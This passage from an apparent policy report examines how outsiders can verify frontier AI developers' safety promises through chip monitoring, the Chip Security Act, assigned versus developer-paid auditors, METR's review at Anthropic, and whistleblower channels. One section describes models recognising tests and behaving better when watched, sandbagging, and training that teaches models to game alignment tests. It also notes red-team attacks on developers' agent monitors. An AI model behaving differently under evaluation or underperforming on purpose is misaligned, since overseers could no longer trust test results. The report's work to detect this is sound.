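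The accounting also has to become more precise as the compute needed falls. A data centre with 100,000 such chips has 9 million chip-days available in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 2.9 million of them, or 32%. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, uses 3.2%. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, the equivalent of today's 10^26 run would use only 1.2% after three years. A log that left 5% of the chip-days unexplained would rule out today's 10^26 run but neither of the smaller ones.

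Re-running a random sample of the work could help a verifier catch false entries in a developer's log. Suppose the log misdescribes 3.2% of the work, and the verifier re-runs 100 randomly chosen pieces of equal size. If re-running a false entry always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.968^100, or about 96%. If only 1.2% of the work is misdescribed, the chance falls to about 70%, but re-running 300 pieces would raise it to about 97%. If each piece were 100 chips working for a day, 300 pieces would take only about 0.3% of the data centre's capacity, so the detection needed for the deterrence condition can take little compute. But to re-run the work, the verifier needs the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets.

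Compute monitoring has three limits, whatever the rate of progress. Any register will omit some chips because they were smuggled or bought before it began. Developers may be able to split a training run across several smaller sites, and as that technique improves, a rule that exempts small sites becomes less reliable. Owners may also pass off one kind of work as another. Each of these limits makes the lack of a record weaker evidence that no training run took place.

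Research is harder still to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that around half of the improvements used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100s or the equivalent. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Research that makes training more efficient can therefore continue largely undetected. However, some ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes enough chips to be noticeable.

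### Which promises monitoring can check

With good records, an outsider could check how large a training run was, where it took place and when. This would be useful for the Californian and EU compute thresholds, because usually only the developer knows how much compute it used. An independent estimate would make it riskier for a developer to falsely claim to be just below a threshold.

Monitoring might also show whether a company has kept a promise to pause, such as Anthropic's delay until January. A verifier with access to the company's data centres or its cloud providers' logs could see whether any very large run had started early, but would still have to distinguish one large run from the many small ones in the company's continuing research.

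Most safety promises are about things other than chip use. None of the four commitments in the White House accord concerns the size or location of training runs. Monitors can't tell from a log of chip use whether a developer tested a model honestly, used it safely inside the company, or reported the results truthfully. Running a model also takes far less compute than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few.

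The four disputed cases from the past two years are a fair test of compute monitoring. It would not have settled how OpenAI's staff understood the clause on GPT-5.3-Codex, whether xAI had meant its honesty limit to cover coding models, or why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It might have helped a little with Google's Deep Think, by showing whether a newer model existed when Google said Deep Think ran on the old one. But proving which model answered users' questions would also have required detailed monitoring of inference.

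### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips, is the closest American legislation comes to compute monitoring. Congressional leaders want to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines. China objected when the plan emerged in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

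Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day that Scott's was the last approval the plan needed from congressional leaders, though the final text had not yet appeared. Both houses still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it.

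The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The original deadline was 180 days, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert that quotes the bill at length. The department has two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so these might not arrive until about 2030.

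The department could choose a weak mechanism. The options include timed signals, inspections of facilities, and attestations by companies, which are only the companies' own word (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Rehman objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for, and that it allows but does not require the department to record each exported chip's location and user. That record may be the most useful part of the bill for anyone who wants to monitor compute later.

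Industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this. Independent experts had already told Reuters that the technology was readily available.

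Nvidia's conduct since then supports Foster. It first offered its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, as software that customers could choose to install, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would expand its export-control programmes and require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. It has given no starting date for the requirement, and Voltgrid News relays a warning that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location. Both sides may therefore be partly right, since checking which country an ordinary customer's chips are in seems feasible now, but securing the check against a foreign intelligence service may not be.

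The Act would have much less effect on domestic developers, because the committee's text covers only chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Most AI chips are in American data centres, and a developer that secretly trained a model in Texas would not have to account for its chips there under this law. The Act would cover the chips that American developers use abroad, and it might lead Nvidia to build better location checks into all its chips if making separate versions for export proved inconvenient. It would also make smuggled chips scarcer, but that would matter little to American developers, who can buy chips legally.

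Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. The system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. The bill could cover domestic developers, depending on who needs a licence. A legislator who wants to monitor them could also take the smaller step of extending the Act's optional record to large groups of chips in the United States.

### Is the chance to build monitoring closing?

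Barnett argues that governments should start building monitoring before they know whether they will need it. To restrain AI development later, they would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. That is getting harder as chips spread to more owners and countries, training gets cheaper, and training across several sites becomes more practical. If developers create a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody may be able to prove that every copy is gone. Governments might discover only afterward that they had waited too long, so Barnett recommends acting early, at what the paper calls "relatively small costs today".

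Barnett classes some of the losses, such as flaws in chip monitoring and the political influence of AI companies, as reversible. The paper classes the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The case for hurrying therefore depends mostly on untracked chips and on algorithms that make training cheaper.

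Unrecorded chips and falling compute requirements are worse together than either is alone. Suppose that 5,000 chips are missing from every record. A 90-day training run today needs 32,000, so the missing chips are too few. But if the compute needed falls threefold a year, they will be enough after about 20 months, even if nobody smuggles any more. A register that starts late will still cover most chips, because the industry is growing fast, but the older unrecorded chips will become more useful every year. This supports Barnett's case for keeping records from now on.

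Monitoring chip production is less urgent. Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold, and that a way to make them without enormous factories is unlikely soon. Several years from now, governments will probably still be able to count chips as they leave the factories, but they won't be able to record the ones that left in the meantime, except from surviving sales records.

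Falling compute needs also count against the argument. If eight H100s are too few to find, a run that needs 32,000 today would become undetectable in about seven and a half years if compute needs fall threefold a year, but in two years if they fall sixtyfold. In the faster case, a mechanism that becomes compulsory a year after the Act passes would be useful against a run of this size for only about a year, and the stronger mechanisms would arrive too late. Fast progress therefore makes it more urgent to begin monitoring, but also reduces what monitoring can achieve. Barnett responds that governments would have to restrict some AI research as well. That would be far more costly and controversial than a register of chips, and much harder to verify.

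Some of the recommendations also have more drawbacks than they seem to. Barnett wants chips that stop working unless they securely report where they are. Timed location checks don't require a shutoff feature, and Nvidia has opposed building "kill switches" into its chips, partly because foreign customers might stop trusting them. Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would rent from large cloud companies instead. This would make chips easier to find but give those companies more power over universities and small firms.

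Barnett, Scher and Thiergart all wrote while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development. A government that might want such a halt could benefit greatly from keeping the option open, even if it is unlikely to use it. Barnett accepts that detailed monitoring of training may be of little direct use to a government that relies mainly on liability or on developers' own reports. The case for keeping the option open is most convincing for cheap measures that take a long time, such as recording chip sales and researching how to verify what chips do. It doesn't show that a regulator should demand full access to developers' workloads now.

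### What monitoring is worth in each scenario

If developers keep their word, monitoring will find few violations. It can still help them prove they are keeping to a limit, which may persuade rivals to do the same. Anthropic's delay would put more pressure on its competitors if they could see that it was real.

The harm monitoring could do in this scenario depends on how detailed it is. A register of chip sales gives the regulator little information that the sellers don't already have, but thieves and saboteurs could use a leaked map of where the chips are. Customer lists are a more serious privacy concern, since a small company may not want Nvidia or a government to know how much computing it rents. Detailed logs could reveal what a developer is researching, and re-running its work would reveal even more, so a leak might harm an honest developer more than years of clean reports would benefit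 the public.

Honest customers also lose time. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. He said that under the new export rules, customers who had passed proper screening were facing "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he was willing to use Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval. This suggests companies will accept a check that comes with something they want, at least when it reveals only where their chips are.

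Monitoring helps somewhat more with developers that give way under pressure. A developer that openly abandons a limit on training may not announce it until it releases the model, whereas records of a large training run could give a regulator several months' notice. The records would also make it harder to reinterpret a limit afterwards, if the rule stated in advance which computation counts. Without that definition, a developer could leave out the later stages of training and argue that it had stayed below the limit.

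The records are most useful when a developer is concealing a large training run, because the factory and the cloud company have already recorded what the developer wants to hide. To keep the run secret, the developer would have to obtain unrecorded chips, persuade other companies to lie, or falsify its logs, and each of these raises the risk of exposure. Even if such concealment seems unlikely, a funder could reasonably pay for a register and for research on verifying logs, because both cost little compared with the harm that an unknown frontier model might do.

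A developer with something to hide may not need a secret data centre. It can train a model openly, report the correct amount of compute and leave out the test in which the model helped plan an attack. Somebody has to test the model or see the original results to find that out.

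## Testing independent evaluators and auditors

An independent evaluator gives a model tasks and records how it performs. An auditor also reads the developer's internal documents, interviews its staff and checks whether the company does what it says it does.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, a report on its test of two OpenAI models. In every run they completed, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help, although nobody had planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start.

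The institute said the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models, so an outside test backed up the developer's unwelcome finding. But the test couldn't show whether the safeguards on the public version work, how well OpenAI protects the models from theft, or what OpenAI's staff let the models do, and an auditor would need to check these.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an abstraction error to judge a whole company by one part of it. A developer may control its best-known product well while its researchers use a riskier version with wider permissions. It may guard the public service but leave the model's weights exposed on another system. Or it may relax a filter the week after the test. In each case the tester's finding is correct, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the whole company.

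### What auditors take on trust

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors see more and accept fewer claims without checking them. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What auditors can find | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Most of what the company tells them |
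| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, samples of training logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
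| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | That nobody has an entirely new way to cheat or a way to break well-studied encryption |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if large investments began soon. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and could benefit from more demand for audits, but they are frank about what the lower levels miss.

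At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors assume that the developer is not concealing breaches, which is a problem for anyone who wants an audit because they fear that it is. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who thinks the company would take any chance to deceive them, at least when the stakes are very high.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Even an auditor with full access may write what the client wants. The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

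Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study chose and paid the private firms that audited them. The firms' staff visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the air and waste water. The rules looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to conduct audits. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

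Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable. Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors presumably often skipped measurements and made up the readings.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put a random 233 under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

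- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen but not when. Half of them took place within ten days of the audit visit.
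- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported readings as within the legal limit 29% of the time. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would presumably look less suspicious than very low readings. False reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common under the new system, a fall of about 80%.

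Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports under each system. The same firms reported more truthfully when a plant could not choose or pay them, which suggests that the old system had not simply attracted dishonest auditors.

Plants also polluted less under the new system. When the researchers measured pollution in both groups about six months after the last audit visits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a moderate difference given how much readings normally varied. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from honest reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

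Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors can accept a higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements may still invent them.

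### From factories to AI companies

Gujarat's old rules failed even though they included auditor certification, rotation and penalties for false reports. A government that required AI auditors to be qualified and to rotate, but still let developers choose and pay them, might repeat that failure. The experiment doesn't prove this would happen in AI, and its authors warn that the results may not apply even to other countries' environmental rules. But the conflict of interest is the same, and an AI developer can offer an auditor far more money than a textile factory can.

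Paying auditors centrally looks easy to copy. If each AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing the six signatories of the White House accord would cost $30 million. For comparison, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A government could also fund the audits through a levy on developers, as long as developers could not withhold the money when they disliked their auditor.

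Random assignment is harder when so few organisations can do the work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a small number of organisations have much experience auditing frontier developers. If three are qualified, each developer will soon know all of them. An auditor that offends one of six possible clients may lose a sixth of its market. Assigning auditors from a central pool would remove that risk, but the same few auditors would learn the secrets of competing companies.

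Back-checks would work better here if they repeated 20% of the tests and document checks in every audit, instead of repeating 20% of the audits. If an auditor had falsified ten results, the chance of catching at least one would then be about 90%. With six audits a year, repeating 20% of them would mean repeating about one, and an auditor who was lenient towards one developer might never face a back-check.

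Accuracy is also harder to measure in AI audits. Gujarat's back-checkers used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious, but two honest experts can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users. Paying auditors for accuracy could therefore work for facts, such as whether a developer's test scores can be reproduced, but would be risky for judgements, because it might reward auditors for agreeing with one another.

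A regulator also has to be able to act on the reports. Plants in Gujarat cut their emissions because bad readings could get them shut down. If an AI developer that fails an audit faces only a small fine or a critical article, it has much less reason to improve.

### Access, standards and publication

Gujarat's auditors at least knew what to measure and what the legal limit was. Signatories of the accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, as Stan reported, but the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter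 rules on qualifications, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

Even an auditor with a broad assignment needs a right of access. Brundage and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on what auditors may examine, with quick mediation if the company objects. If the company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditors to draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do. Withholding a file to hide a problem would then count against the developer.

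The choice of standard can decide an audit's result. If auditors check a developer only against its own safety framework, a company with vague promises will pass more easily than one with precise promises. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own tests and to compare the company with the law, industry best practice, and its own policies. That would at least stop a developer from improving its result by weakening its framework.

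Publishing results is also a problem, because some findings would help attackers or competitors. Sato, who works at METR, wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR's public report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said these omissions did not affect the conclusions or the tone, and considered OpenAI's review of the text reasonable because METR had not intended the report as formal oversight. An audit that a regulator relies on should meet a higher standard.

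Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before publication. This is good for safety, but it can make a company look more careful than it was when the auditors arrived. A dated list of problems found and fixed would correct that impression without revealing how to exploit unfixed problems.

Finally, somebody has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body like the one a 2002 law created to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The proposed body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. American companies still pay their own financial auditors, so a similar body would provide something like Gujarat's back-checks but not its central pool.

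### METR inside Anthropic

METR recently worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI is speeding up the company's research. This is probably the closest an outside evaluator has publicly come to auditing a frontier developer on a question the developer considers highly sensitive. The answer matters because a company whose models greatly speed up the development of their successors may leave everyone else little time to prepare.

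METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. In length and method, the review seems closest to AAL-2, but it covered only one kind of risk.

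METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied heavily on Anthropic's own index of test scores, which showed a rate 1.9 times as fast. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' are.

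The public can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

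Earlier redactions had mattered less. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version but let METR read them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could say that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Secrecy seems to have grown as the evidence became more useful to competitors, which is also when outsiders have the most reason to see it.

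METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate slightly under 2 and judged it more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also conceded there that the true figure might plausibly be above 2, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

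METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic seems to have described a close call publicly in the way that suited it, though its statement was defensible if read literally. Only somebody who had seen both the public statement and the document Anthropic gave METR could have noticed the difference. This doesn't look like concealment, because Anthropic provided that document itself. A developer that meant to deceive METR could have left the less reassuring sentence out of both versions.

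METR doesn't exactly fit either of the two types of auditor. Anthropic chose it, as with a developer-paid auditor, but other people pay for its work. Anthropic could therefore put pressure on METR by withdrawing access, but not by withholding a fee. So far, Anthropic has instead expanded that access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that a METR team was getting employee-like access and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR staff have almost the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). These arrangements are still Anthropic's choice, and nothing suggests that its rivals have to match them.

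### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest developer and a well-paid auditor can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Developers and outside testers have reported models writing in their reasoning that a task looks artificial, and in some cases behaving better when they did. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR raised this concern in its March review of Claude Opus 4.6 because it could weaken tests of whether the model behaves as intended. It is uncertain how much this distorts current results, partly because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

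Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and never takes the action in those. An evaluator who runs 500 tests should expect one forbidden action instead of ten, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If the model never recognised a test, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 24,000. Running 5,000 tests would almost certainly reveal the problem, but the measured rate would still be only a tenth of the real one.

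Training can create this problem without anybody intending it. If developers repeatedly correct a model on tasks that resemble the tests, it may learn only how to behave on such tasks, and the developers may sincerely believe its good scores. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game tests of their alignment.

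Plants in Gujarat had a similar opportunity. Auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day. Surprise visits solve that problem for factories. An evaluator testing a model also has to make the test look like ordinary work, for example by reusing tasks from real customers, or watch what the model does in actual use. Examining the model's internal processing may help too. Brundage and colleagues expect that, starting at AAL-2, auditors will use access to a model's internals to investigate sandbagging, where a model performs worse than it could.

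When a model may recognize that it is being tested, evaluators can trust a demonstration of danger more than an apparent absence of it. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in breaking into the UK institute's simulated network is strong evidence of ability, whether or not the model knew the network was a simulation. A model that fails such a test may lack the ability or may be holding back.

### Secrecy, delay, capture and empty standards

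Developers worry that evaluators will leak their secrets, and evaluators are targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key in March and used a lot of its credit on public models. In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

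Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, as the METR team at Anthropic now does to some extent. Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing secrets among auditors so that no one person knows everything. Secure computing environments can hide the tests from the developer and the model from the tester, but Anthropic and the UK institute had tried one such system only on small models that were not in public use. The redactions are a different problem, because publishing the redacted material would itself help competitors. A regulator or oversight body could read the full version. The public would then have to trust another institution, but would not be relying on the developer's word alone.

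A developer that releases models every month or two can't wait eleven weeks for a full audit each time. But it could wait for a short model test while a slower audit of the company continued. The METR case shows that delay can also harm the public instead of the developer. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's mid-July models in early November, when the company was already working on newer ones.

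Capture, where auditors come to serve the companies they check, is a serious danger in a field this small. Evaluators depend on developers for access, and their staff may hope to work for a developer later. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between evaluators and developers, and public disclosure of financial ties. METR's record is mildly reassuring. In May 2026 METR publicly concluded that the research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. But this example involves only one evaluator and one developer, and Anthropic may have reacted better than others would.

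Assigned auditors can also be captured. A government that wants its companies to win a race with China might appoint lenient auditors, while a government hostile to a company might use audits to punish it for its politics. The body that assigns auditors therefore needs some independence from the current government. Selecting auditors at random from a published list would allow less favouritism than letting an official choose.

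Cotra raises perhaps the hardest objection, that it is too early to talk about auditing because there is too little to audit against. The science of how people might lose control of AI is young. Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape control, so an official-looking certificate could give false comfort. Cotra wants the evidence to be more public so that researchers can work out better standards.

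This objection seems right about verdicts such as "safe" but weaker for factual checks. METR did not need a settled theory of AI risk to see that Anthropic expressed less confidence in its private report than in the public one. An auditor can also establish whether the developer ran a promised test, whether the tested model is the one customers use, and whether managers followed their own release procedure. Auditors could start with such facts and leave out the verdict on safety until the methods improve.

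### Developer-paid and assigned auditors compared

A developer that keeps its word will choose a competent auditor, answer questions freely and fix what the auditor finds. An auditor paid by such a developer can be very useful for catching honest mistakes. Work by outsiders whom companies let in voluntarily provides some evidence of this. METR lists two exercises, at Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October, in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking the systems the companies use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new weaknesses both times.

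An assigned auditor would add little in this scenario and might do worse, because the developer may distrust someone it did not choose and an official may assign someone less skilled. But the public would have more reason to believe a good result, which would help an honest company whose rivals also claim to be safe.

Outsiders most need an independent audit when a developer is giving way under pressure, but that is also when an auditor paid by the developer is weakest. As a launch approaches, the company can narrow the next audit, give the auditor less time or hire a friendlier firm, all without lying to anybody. The auditor knows this and may soften an unwelcome finding. Publishing the contract and every change to it would help, because outsiders could then see the company weakening its audits.

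The assigned auditor has its largest advantage here, because the developer can't change the scope or replace the auditor in a difficult month. AAL-2 access is enough to catch cherry-picked results and ignored procedures. Gujarat's plants are a fairly close comparison, since the new system there mainly stopped readings from being adjusted to just under the limit. Someone who can pass only one bill could reasonably insist on assignment and central payment before asking for much deeper access.

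If a developer conceals breaches, an auditor it pays at AAL-1 or AAL-2 offers hardly any protection. The company can pick a lenient firm and withhold the worst evidence, so a clean report is very weak evidence of compliance. Like a bare pledge, such a report can also discourage legislators from funding anything stronger.

An assigned auditor is more likely than a developer-paid one to report what it sees, but it may see no more. At AAL-1, even an independent auditor still relies on the developer's statements. It needs access closer to AAL-3, and records from chip suppliers and cloud companies that the developer doesn't control. Even then, an auditor is unlikely to ask about a model or test result that nobody has mentioned. Employees may know where to look, but they have to feel safe telling an outsider. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, in a dispute that one of them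 linked to contact with METR, may have made employees feel less safe doing so.

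## Testing whistleblower channels

Employees may see things that an auditor would never think to ask about. A whistleblower channel is any arrangement for receiving reports of wrongdoing or danger, usually from people inside the organisation responsible, and for protecting those who make them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, counts whistleblower protection among the main ways to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

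### From a first doubt to an official response

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer notices that the published safety report omits a test in which a model helped plan an attack on a water supply. There may be an innocent explanation, such as her colleagues finding a fault in the test and repeating it. She would like to ask somebody independent, but her contract probably forbids her to discuss the company's work with outsiders, so if she is cautious she may not tell anyone.

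If she goes on, she will probably tell her manager. That may be enough if the omission was a mistake, but the manager may also be under pressure to release the model. This seems to have happened before the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress say two employees raised concerns that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. OpenAI reportedly ignored them. In October OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, which suggests the two employees were right about the monitoring.

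An engineer whose manager does nothing can resign and speak out, but this may be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to choose between nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned and his freedom to criticise the company. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Anyone who did sign such an agreement would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

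The law may not help her either. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. For example, leaving a result out of a safety report might break SB 53 if the omission makes the report misleading, but training a dangerous model and describing it accurately might not break any law.

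Even where the law forbids retaliation, an employee may have to show why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and other staff will have noticed this.

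Suppose an engineer reports a missing test to a government office. To judge whether the test mattered, the office needs technical knowledge and a right to see the original record. An office with neither has to rely on the developer's explanation. If the office does not act, the next employee with a concern has less reason to take the risk of reporting it.

### Thirty well-known cases

The best evidence on who gets through all these steps comes from other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 facts about each case. Where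 they couldn't establish a fact in every case, they gave a range.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and roughly four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30%, and at least four people received death threats. Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, although a third or more also had a grudge.

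The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded. It excludes employees who stayed silent or whose warnings nobody read, so the figures can't show how much retaliation deters people. If fear had silenced nine witnesses in ten, the same 30 cases might still have come out. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who knew and said nothing, but that information was sparse.

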